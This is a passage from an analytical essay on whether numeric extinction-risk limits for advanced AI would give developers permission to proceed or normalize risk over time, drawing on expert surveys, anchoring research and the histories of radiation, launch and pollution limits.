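The risk is about 10,500 times the limit of one in a million per year. Developers would have to reduce it by that factor or stop, so they could hardly cite the limit as permission to continue. Even if the regulator loosened the limit a thousandfold, to one in 1,000 per year, the risk would still be more than ten times too high. If ten companies contributed equally to the risk, each would still exceed the original limit by a factor of about 1,050.

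On these figures, only a limit above about 1% per year would let development continue, and a company could not easily present such a limit as reassuring. Someone who thinks the risk is this high should find a strict limit very attractive, because it would amount to a ban on development until the technology became far safer.

The critic can answer that developers may choose the limit, produce the estimate, or do both. A company that wants to proceed could close the 10,500-fold gap by moving each number part of the way. It could set its limit at one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times looser than one in a million. It would then need experts who also put the risk at about one in 10,000, which is 105 times lower than 1.05%. The model would pass, and neither choice would look outrageous by itself.

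Honest people disagree by factors this large, so the company wouldn't need to lie. In 2023 Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers about ASL-3 models, for which Anthropic had already specified the safeguards it considered sufficient. Some put the yearly chance that such a model would cause extinction above 1%, and as high as 5%. At 5%, a model would be 50,000 times over a limit of one in a million. A company that consulted more optimistic people could report that the same model was well under the limit.

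Outsiders can challenge a published risk estimate, but Kent's criticism of the Brookhaven panel didn't stop the collider. So the reply succeeds if someone independent of the developer controls both the limit and the estimate. If the developer controls either one, the objection that a limit gives permission remains plausible, because the company can cite the limit as authority without being much restrained by it.

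### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues, who favor regulators, also mention that one could instead decide whether a risk is acceptable by asking whether the people who face it have consented. No one can get consent from all eight billion people alive, or from people who haven't been born. A public consultation, of the kind the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held in the 1980s, is a partial substitute. But a national regulator consults and answers to one country, while the risk of extinction falls on every country.

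In the fall of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements about thresholds to experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Respondents scored each statement from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. About 127 of them answered the questions on who should set thresholds of any kind, whether for risk, capabilities or computing power:

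| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

No statement in the survey scored lower than the one that would let companies set the thresholds. The experts didn't want governments to decide alone either, which differs somewhat from the answer Koessler and colleagues gave, though Schuett worked on both papers. A panel would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient limit, but it could also spread responsibility so widely that nobody felt any, which is one of the critic's fears.

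The experts were nearly as worried about the risk estimates. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They also thought that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes such thresholds hard to apply (1.23). They agreed most strongly, out of all the statements in the survey, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties to do this (1.28) but were moderately willing to let the companies do it themselves (0.79).

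The experts' average rating was exactly zero for the statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not lead to a strict rule such as "do not deploy". They agreed much more readily that a company over the threshold should examine its system further before releasing it (1.49). This matters for the permission version because the 10,500-fold argument assumes that a developer over the limit has to stop. A limit that allows release when it is met, but only requires more study when it is exceeded, can never end a project.

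The respondents also supported a pair of risk thresholds like the British nuclear regulator's, an upper one for unacceptable risks (1.25) and a lower one for "broadly acceptable" risks that need no further safeguards (0.91). Critics who worry that limits give developers permission should object mainly to the lower threshold, because developers must stop if they exceed the upper one but may stop trying to reduce risk once they are below the lower one.

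When Schuett and colleagues asked whose views should inform thresholds, AI companies (1.12) scored slightly higher than the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and much higher than the general public (0.66). Some participants doubted that the public knew enough to contribute. For most harms, affected people and the public can reasonably be treated as separate groups, but extinction would affect everyone. An expert who wants to hear from those affected therefore has to hear from the public, even if most people can't follow a risk model.

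The survey can't show how many experts reject thresholds altogether, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate. They acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and four participants complained that the fixed answers were too restrictive for anyone who disagreed with the survey's assumptions. The results also show only what a group of specialists considered legitimate in 2024, not whether a limit would make the public more willing to let developers proceed.

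Another possibility is to divide the work. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos, Campos and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance that policymakers have chosen in advance. Developers would no longer set the limit, but they would keep some control over the estimate, because they would produce the first version and know far more about their systems than the auditors. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often lack access to the inner workings of AI models.

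Touzet and colleagues also looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk. All five combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its calculated risk, like aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A company that is under the limit therefore still doesn't have permission to proceed until it meets these requirements. Such requirements are hard to write for AI because developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and can't yet guarantee much about how the models will behave. An AI regulator that adopted a numeric limit today would therefore have to depend on it more than aviation regulators depend on theirs, with much less reliable risk estimates.

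## Does a published number change what people will accept?

If a regulator relied heavily on one number, its effect on the people who saw it would matter. The drift version of the objection assumes that directors, officials and voters get used to a published limit and then judge later risks against it. Psychologists have studied anchoring for more than fifty years, and it can move people's judgments down as well as up.

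### How anchoring works

In the classic experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Its size was

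(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36,

so the guesses moved a little over a third as far as the wheel did. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it, but stop too soon.

The number on the wheel carried no information about Africa, but a citizen with no idea what risk is tolerable might reasonably treat a regulator's limit as expert advice. Relying on the limit in this way wouldn't be a bias, though a critic of limits would dislike the resulting change in what people accept as much as one caused by bias.

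Even an implausible number may work as an anchor. In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie ask readers whether the average temperature in San Francisco is above or below 558 degrees, and warn them that the question would probably affect their estimate. If that is right, a company could shift opinion by proposing a limit that everyone finds ridiculous.

Courtroom studies are closer to policy, because no fact settles how much money makes up for an injury or how much risk to accept. In 1996 the psychologists Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein published a study of mock jurors called "The More You Ask For, the More You Get". Larger demands from the injured person produced larger awards when everything else was equal, according to *Anchoring Bias in Jury Trials*, a guide for attorneys from the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

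A legal cap on damages is the nearest thing to a published limit. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment by Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell, in which Canadian trial judges set damages for pain and suffering in an imaginary case. Half of them first read a reminder that Canadian law caps such damages at $300,000. These judges awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others.

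This is probably the best experimental evidence for the drift version. The cap only forbade awards above $300,000 and gave no information about what this particular injury deserved, yet it seems to have raised the awards that professional judges gave. A board that would have accepted a risk of at most one in ten million might likewise accept more after reading that the limit was one in a million.

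But the awards rose because the judges would otherwise have chosen about $50,000, far below the cap. If the injury had been severe enough that they wanted to award a million dollars, the cap would have forced them to award less. The experiment therefore supports the drift version only for people who would otherwise accept less risk than the limit allows.

The strength of the effect is also hard to predict. The wheel moved guesses by about a third of the distance between its two numbers, and the cap doubled awards, but in both cases people were choosing within a fairly narrow range, whereas tolerances for extinction could differ by a factor of a million or more.

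### How the public's estimates fell

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, has seen answers about extinction vary that widely. It asked 912 college graduates how likely various disasters were by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Specialists gave similar answers, 6% and 3%, and people with a record of accurate forecasts gave somewhat lower ones, 1% and 0.38%.

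The institute then asked the same graduates again in a different way. They saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills a given person over a lifetime, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer was one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction from AI. Compared with the first answers, the estimates had fallen by factors of

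0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000 and 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

The new question contained no argument about AI, so its form must have caused most of the change. The institute had both added the examples and replaced percentages with odds, and either could have had this effect. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 2% because that looks like a small percentage. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed something similar when they gave people figures for which another group's answers implied odds of nine to one. The median reply was only three to one. They suggested that people may start from even odds and not move far enough away.

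Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, discusses the result in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then put the chance at about 15%.

In later work, Karger and his colleagues removed the lowest of the example probabilities, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were badly calibrated or just trying to convey that the risk was tiny. The institute had not yet tested specialists or skilled forecasters, who had usually thought about the question before and might be less influenced by the examples.

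All of these questions asked for estimates, and none asked the graduates what chance of extinction they would accept. Still, I expect answers about tolerance to be at least as sensitive to wording, since people have had even less practice with such questions. A regulator that consulted the public before setting a limit might get "1%" if its form asked for a percentage and "one in ten million" if the form mentioned lightning, so it could choose the form that produced the answer it wanted.

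The result also suggests that a strict limit might lower people's estimates of the risk as well as their tolerance for it, a danger not covered by the drift version. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and would accept at most 1%, so she opposes developing it. She then reads that the official limit is one in a million. Her tolerance falls to 0.1%, but she also comes to assume that AI can't be very dangerous, and her estimate falls to 0.01%. She now supports developing AI, despite her stricter standard, because her estimate of the risk has fallen below it.

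### The numbers people have already heard

A new limit would join a debate already full of large percentages, most of them estimates. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He didn't say that "really, really badly" meant extinction, or that a 25% chance was acceptable. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* still described his estimate as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

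In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a slightly different version of the question before the event began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. People who attend such events are hardly typical, but at least in some circles a figure like one in a million would now look surprisingly low.

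People may also copy each other's estimates. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post by someone whose own estimate is about 80%, criticizes "outside-view cascades", in which people defer to one another's opinions instead of examining the arguments. The writer adds that people may hesitate to share a belief when they can easily see that others don't hold it, but expects that much of this would happen even if nobody stated a number.

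Figures for how much risk is worth taking are rarer, and the best known come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

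0.01 × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < 0.10,

which means as long as the ratio in brackets is below ten. It starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying.

How fast it rises depends on how much people still gain from extra consumption once they are rich. Under *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio then reaches ten only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction over that time is

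1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33.

This is the source of the claim that economics can justify a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio has to stay below five. The ratio is already six, so under the same model the AI should be shut down at once. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking:

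| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These figures are the risk tolerances of an imaginary planner with specified preferences. The planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter cutoffs.

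Such qualifications are easily lost. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones found "people would accept a substantial chance that AI would end humanity". Jones's finding came from a model, not a survey, though the article does explain the model and quotes him more carefully. In later slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones argues that even a society that cared nothing for future generations should spend heavily on making AI safer. In his simulations, optimal spending averaged about 8% of national income. I suspect far fewer people will remember that number than the one-in-three figure.

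The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at a still higher figure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a superintelligent AI which didn't kill them would extend this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 0.97.

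If the AI extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to one in three.

Bostrom heads his tables of such results "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes 97% look like a recommended limit. The figure is a break-even point for the average remaining life of people alive today, and it leaves out future generations. The calculation also compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting for safety research, the best choice in his models is often a delay, usually of a few years at most. An online critic pointed out that the simple model would equally justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

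A very high number can also repel people. Bostrom's paper shocked the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had known him as a leading advocate of reducing such risks. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reader's anger doesn't show how the public would respond, but an experimenter shouldn't assume that everyone moves toward a number they find outrageous.

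Some people who fear extinction already use strict limits to make high numbers look bad. One online list collects the limits that engineers set for buildings, bridges, dams and aircraft. According to the list, American bridge designers aim for a yearly failure chance of around one in 300,000, and a one-in-16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable for the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper. The compiler thinks many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives, and evidently expects the comparison to make them less comfortable.

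### Which way would a limit pull?

The same published limit could make some people stricter and others more permissive. Suppose the limit is one in a million, people count in factors of ten, and they move a third of the way toward the limit, as they roughly did with the wheel. Someone who would have accepted one in 1,000 moves to one in 10,000, which is ten times stricter. Someone who would have accepted only one in a billion moves to one in 100 million, which is ten times looser.

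So the psychological argument depends on how many people would accept more risk than the limit allows and how many would accept less. Surveys that ask the public what chance of extinction it would accept are hard to find. Pollsters and researchers ask instead how likely extinction is, or whether people are worried. High estimates of the risk don't show how much of it people would accept. A person who has heard "25%" many times may have come to see 1% as modest, and a limit of one in a million should then make that person stricter. Another person may have heard the same figure and concluded that nobody should build the technology at all.

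A limit's effect is hardest to predict for people who would accept no risk at all. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to them, because zero is infinitely many factors of ten below any limit. They might ignore the limit or find it offensive, as many people do when someone puts a price on a life. But some might start to think that the sensible question is how much risk to allow. That would be the normalization critics fear, even if the limit made everyone else stricter.

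### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same AI project, with the same benefits, to a large random sample of the public. One group would see no number. Other groups would read that a regulator had limited the risk to one in a million, that it had limited the risk to 1%, or that experts estimated the risk at 10%. Another group would see "one in a million" in an unrelated sentence, perhaps about a lottery. If that group's answers shifted as much as those of the people who read about the one-in-a-million limit, the cause would be anchoring rather than trust in the regulator.

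Everyone would then state the highest chance of extinction they would accept, and could answer "none". Half would answer in percentages and half in odds, since the Forecasting Research Institute's result suggests that the answer format could affect responses more than the limit does. Participants would also estimate the actual risk and decide whether the project should go ahead, in case the limit made them stricter about the risk they would accept but more optimistic about the actual risk.

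The researchers should separately report the share of people who answer "none", because that share could change while the median stays the same. If half the public would answer "none", the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%.

A single session can't test whether people get used to a limit. The researchers would have to remind one group of the one-in-a-million limit every few weeks for perhaps six months, then tell them that the regulator proposed to raise it to two in a million. A second group would hear about the old limit and the proposal on the same day. If the drift version is right, the first group should be more willing than the second to raise the limit. Ideally the researchers would repeat this with company directors and safety staff, who would work with a real limit far more often than the public.

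## Do published safety limits loosen over time?

Regulators have been revising numeric safety limits for about a century, and the best-documented limits have mostly become tighter. This counts against the drift version of the objection, in which people get used to a published limit and then raise it. But two of these limits have come under political pressure in the United States since 2025, and AI companies have loosened several promises that never contained a number.

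### Radiation doses for workers

The longest series of limits covers people who work with radiation. Early committees set a "tolerance dose", an amount they thought a worker could absorb every day without harm. The roentgen, the unit used in the 1930s, measures how strongly x-rays ionize air. The rem measures the dose a person's body receives, adjusted for how harmful that type of radiation is. For x-rays, one roentgen is roughly one rem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the main international body, is an independent group of specialists whose recommendations many governments copy into law.

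| Date | Who recommended it | Limit | Approximate yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | ICRP | 0.2 roentgen a day | 60 rem |
| 1934 or 1936 | American advisory committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 30 rem |
| 1949 | American, British and Canadian experts | 0.3 rem a week to the bone marrow | 15 rem |
| 1957 | ICRP | 5 rem a year | 5 rem |
| 1990 | ICRP | 10 rem over five years, with at most 5 in any one year | 2 rem on average |

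*History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the American figure to 1936, though other accounts give 1934, and adds that the Manhattan Project used it for its workers. ICRP still recommends the 1990 average of 2 rem (20 millisieverts).

The early limits rested on little more than an absence of visible injuries. In the 1920s Arthur Mutscheller estimated the doses of doctors and technicians who worked in shielded x-ray rooms, saw that none of them seemed hurt, and divided by ten to be safe. Later committees had better evidence. In the 1950s they tightened the limit, partly because an early analysis of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors added to their worry about inherited damage. It seemed to show a change in the ratio of boys to girls among the survivors' children. By the time specialists realized the analysis was wrong, leukemia and then other cancers were appearing among the survivors,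 which gave the committees a good reason to keep the tighter limit.

In 1977 ICRP kept the 5-rem limit but gave it a new justification. It reasoned that radiation workers' risk of dying from their exposure should, on average, be no higher than the risk of dying in an accident in a safe industry, which was about one in 10,000 per year. ICRP estimated that each rem carried about a one-in-10,000 chance of fatal cancer, and it expected the average worker to receive less than 1 rem a year. During the 1980s, new data on the atomic bomb survivors raised the estimated risk per rem to about four in 10,000, so ICRP cut the limit.

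It didn't cut the limit by as much as the estimate had risen, though. For a worker exposed right up to the limit, the estimated yearly risk of fatal cancer was

5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 in 1977 and 2 × 0.0004 = 0.0008 in 1990.

The dose limit fell by 60%, while the risk that ICRP knowingly allowed at the limit rose by 60%. Workers were still safer, because the old limit had been about four times as dangerous as ICRP believed. But whether ICRP became stricter depends on whether we compare the doses or the risks it knowingly allowed. AI companies' capability thresholds could have the same problem. If researchers discover that a given level of ability is four times as dangerous as they thought, a company that keeps the same threshold is accepting four times the risk it intended.

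The United States did keep its limit for workers at 5 rem in its 1991 rules, despite ICRP's new advice, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to develop a case for a lower limit. In 2021 the NRC also refused petitions to raise the limit to 10 rem, which relied on the idea that small doses of radiation are good for people. Because officials have refused to move the limit in either direction, it may well have become a reference point, as the drift version assumes, but it hasn't risen.

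### The order to reconsider

These rules rest on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, however small the dose is. Because the model treats no dose as entirely safe, the NRC requires nuclear plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when workers are already under the 5 rem limit. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both the model and the ALARA requirement, and to consider "determinate" limits, below which radiation would count as safe.

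The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. According to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026), the agency kept the linear model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which cancer risk disappears. It also kept the yearly limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but it proposed deleting ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, from its rules.

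The NRC would replace ALARA with specific precautions at specific doses. A plant would still have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below 5 rem, the plant could decline further protection by showing that it cost too much. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC gives $5,200 for each rem spared to one person as an example of a reasonable cost. At four fatal cancers per 10,000 rem, this comes to about $13 million per death prevented. The NRC observes that plants generally spend much more than $5,200 to avoid a rem, so some would probably spend less under the new rule and expose their workers to more radiation.

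The proposal would also loosen some numbers. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25. The NRC refused that yearly figure in 2021, but the proposal would allow it only as an exception. An American recommendation of 1958 also used a running total, of 5 rem for every year of age past 18. The constraint on radioactive emissions from a site would rise from 10 to 25 thousandths of a rem per year. Companies could also apply for higher public dose limits case by case.

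These changes were not yet final in early December 2026, so the old rules still applied. The order gave the NRC 18 months, and Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials said in March they were on track to finish by November 23. By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 17, 2027 as the date for the final radiation rule.

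Supporters of the change have a reasonable complaint. The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, says ALARA was supposed to balance costs against benefits but often came to mean reducing doses for its own sake. The NRC also argues that inspectors and plants applied it without any sensible stopping point. A rule that required huge spending to avoid trivial doses could keep a useful reactor from being built.

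But the timing suggests that the science was not the only reason. The NRC had defended ALARA as recently as 2021, and it acknowledges that its description of the duty at that time "remains true today". Demand for electricity, however, had grown. Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear power, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connects this with the boom in data centers and AI. The NRC lists global competition in AI among its reasons for acting urgently.

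The drift version of the objection depends on this sort of pressure, yet the main limit of 5 rem did not change. The proposed rule instead weakens the duty to keep reducing doses below that limit. The NRC could find no evidence for a new limit, but it could easily call the word "reasonably" subjective. If the rule becomes final, a dose under 5 rem will come closer to being acceptable just because it is under the limit. That supports Beck's complaint that people stop asking about the permitted dose more than it supports a prediction that the permitted dose will rise.

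### Rockets, bombs and dirty air

The US limit on public risk from rocket launches looks like a much clearer case of loosening. Until 2016, the FAA allowed at most 30 expected public casualties (deaths or serious injuries) per million commercial launches. It then raised the figure to 100, which on paper more than tripled the limit.

The two figures count different things, however. The old limit applied separately to three hazards: falling debris, toxic gases, and the blast wave from a distant explosion. A launch could use up the allowance for all three, which gave a total of

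3 × 30 = 90 expected casualties per million launches.

The new limit of 100 applies to the three together. The FAA loosened the limit by only about 11% for a launch that was equally dangerous in all three ways, but more than tripled it for one whose danger came almost entirely from debris. The FAA wanted a single total partly because that matched how the military and NASA already judged launches from their own sites. It left the separate limit for any one member of the public at one in a million per launch.

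A limit per launch also allows more total harm as launches become more common. American commercial launches have grown roughly tenfold since 2016, so the rule would now allow about ten times as many casualties each year. This increase matters far more than the 11%, and it happened without any change to the rule. An extinction limit applied to each new AI model would have the same weakness.

Limits on accidental nuclear explosions moved the other way. In *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser describes a 1955 Army study that based its limits on how often natural disasters did similar damage in the United States. The acceptable chance of an accidental explosion there was one in 100,000 per year for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 per year for a less powerful atomic bomb. A later military study proposed that each stored hydrogen bomb should have at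 most a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding by accident during its life. With 10,000 such bombs, the overall chance would be about one in 1,000.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set much stricter criteria. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime, a hundred times stricter than the figure for stored hydrogen bombs. In an accident such as a fire or plane crash, it had to be below one in a million. For 30,000 weapons, the first criterion allows a total chance of about one in 33,000 in normal conditions.

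Several bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed by then, including one in Greenland two months before Walske issued the criteria. Engineers had also learned more about how fire and damaged wiring could defeat a weapon's safety devices. But many weapons designed before 1968 stayed in service for decades without meeting the new limits. The limits were also secret when officials set them, so they can show whether officials got used to a number but not whether the public did.

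Air pollution is a better test of a public limit. In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limit on fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The limit was a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and the EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, mainly because a growing number of studies linked the particles to early deaths at lower and lower concentrations. The law also helped, because it requires the EPA to review the limit every five years and, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001, forbids the agency to consider costs when setting it.

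The EPA didn't always tighten the limit when it could have. In 2006 it kept 15 although its scientific advisers wanted a lower number, and a court later told it to reconsider. In 2020 it kept 12. Under the second Trump administration, it announced in March 2025 that it would revisit its latest limit, 9. That November it asked a federal court to strike that limit down, arguing that the previous administration had cut short the review required by law. If the court agrees, the limit would rise to 12, still tighter than where it began, because of an election rather than because people had slowly got used to dirty air.

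Governments agreed in 2010 to hold global warming below 2°C. In 2015 they tightened this to "well below" 2°C and agreed to try to stay within 1.5°C. But the world kept warming, and 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

### AI promises without numbers

AI companies have been much quicker to loosen their commitments. In its first scaling policy, which was at the center of the 2023 dispute, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It retreated from that promise in its third policy, released in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute called this a "walk-back".

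According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached a danger they had named in advance. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. The experts who graded the companies complained of a "moving goalpost".

OpenAI added such a condition to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that loosening its requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

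These conditions are better than none, but the check on overall risk could fail when small increases add up. Suppose the systems already on the market carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and a company's new model would add 0.05 percentage points. The company could fairly call this a small increase. If 20 companies did the same, they would together double the risk, though none had meaningfully increased it alone. As with Beck's pesticides, only a single limit covering all of them together would prevent this.

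The companies have a serious reason for these changes, since one that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Within days of one another in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, all this support is conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms everyone can verify. No company promised to stop first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

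So safety commitments can loosen quickly even when they contain no number for anyone to get used to. This weakens the drift version as an argument against numbers in particular, since a company that refuses to publish one may drift anyway. But a number might not have held either, because Anthropic could have revised a limit of one in a million just as it revised its promise to pause. The 5-rem limit has been in the NRC's rules since 1991, while Anthropic's promise lasted less than three years. The limit is law and the promise was voluntary, which probably explains more of the difference than the presence of a number does.

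### How much the history can prove

Other cases could make the record look worse. In 1974 Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, mainly to save fuel. It allowed 65 on some rural highways in 1987 and abolished the national limit in 1995. In 2011, within days of the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan raised the dose limit for emergency workers there from 100 to 250 millisieverts. It mostly withdrew the higher limit that December. Japanese officials raised the limit just when it restricted emergency work, which is close to what critics of numeric limits fear, but they had an excellent reason because workers had to cool the reactors.

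The answer also depends on the starting date. American limits for radiation workers have fallen a lot since the 1930s, but they have stayed flat since 1991, and a proposal to loosen the rules has followed. Famous limits may also be unusual, because specialists write histories of the ones that lasted, and hardly anyone remembers a limit that a regulator quietly dropped after five years. A fairer test would follow every numeric safety limit in force in a given year, such as 1970, to the present.

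Even a favorable result from that test might not apply to extinction limits. The first limit on x-rays, proposed in 1902, was roughly the smallest dose that visibly fogged a photographic plate, about 3,000 rem a year by modern estimates. When a limit starts that high, almost any revision will lower it. An extinction limit of one in a million would start out strict compared with many AI researchers' estimates of the current risk, and it would have far more room to rise than to fall.

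The limits in these cases also tightened largely because people got hurt. Committees counted cancers among bomb survivors, epidemiologists counted deaths in polluted cities, and the Air Force lost bombers carrying hydrogen bombs. Nobody could tighten a limit after extinction, so regulators would have to learn from smaller AI accidents, which may have little in common with the one that would kill everyone. Meanwhile, pressures to loosen a limit, such as a race with China or the billions of dollars spent training a model, would exist from the start.

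### Can the law stop a limit from loosening?

Legislators can forbid a regulator to weaken its own standards. American law, for example, lets the Energy Department raise the minimum energy efficiency of household appliances but not lower it.

This rule has been upheld in court. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration tried to lower it to 12 before the new standard took effect. Environmental groups, consumer groups and several states sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no power to lower the standard. The minimum of 13 took effect in 2006.

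The number made this case much easier to decide, because a judge can see that 12 is lower than 13. If the law had required air conditioners to be "as efficient as reasonably achievable", the department could have argued that the phrase had always meant 12. A rule against weakening Anthropic's promise to pause would have the same problem, because lawyers could dispute whether a new paragraph was weaker than the old one.

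But a number can also hide a change. In July 2026 the NRC announced its radiation proposal under a headline saying it "Reaffirms Current Safety Standards", and it could point to the dose limits it had kept (NRC 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, responded to the same proposal with *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. A reader who checked only the main limits would have sided with the NRC. In the rocket case, by contrast, the number made a modest change look like a tripling.

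An AI company could also hide a loosening by keeping its limit at one in a million and adopting a new method that gives lower risk estimates. Under the appliance law, if the Energy Department changes its test procedure in a way that alters measured efficiency, it must adjust the standard to match. An AI regulator could likewise make companies run each new estimation method on their old models and publish the old and new estimates together. If the new method cut every estimate by a factor of ten, outsiders could see the drop and question it.

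A complete ban on loosening has drawbacks. Regulators sometimes tighten a limit because of a mistake, as radiation committees partly did in the 1950s, and a ban would keep the tighter limit in place even if no better reason for it turned up. Officials who know they can never loosen a limit may also choose a lax one to begin with. And a legislature that wants a looser limit can repeal the ban.

Slower procedures avoid some of this. The NRC had to publish its radiation proposal, explain it at length and give the public 45 days to comment. Zhang reports that the Energy Department made a similar change to its own rules in 2025 without a public process. An AI company could go further than the NRC and agree that any looser limit needs an outside body's approval and takes effect only after a year. If the company had just finished a model with an estimated risk of two in a million, its directors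 could still vote to raise a limit of one in a million, but the new limit wouldn't take effect in time for them to release that model.

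## Does saying nothing normalize the risk just as much?

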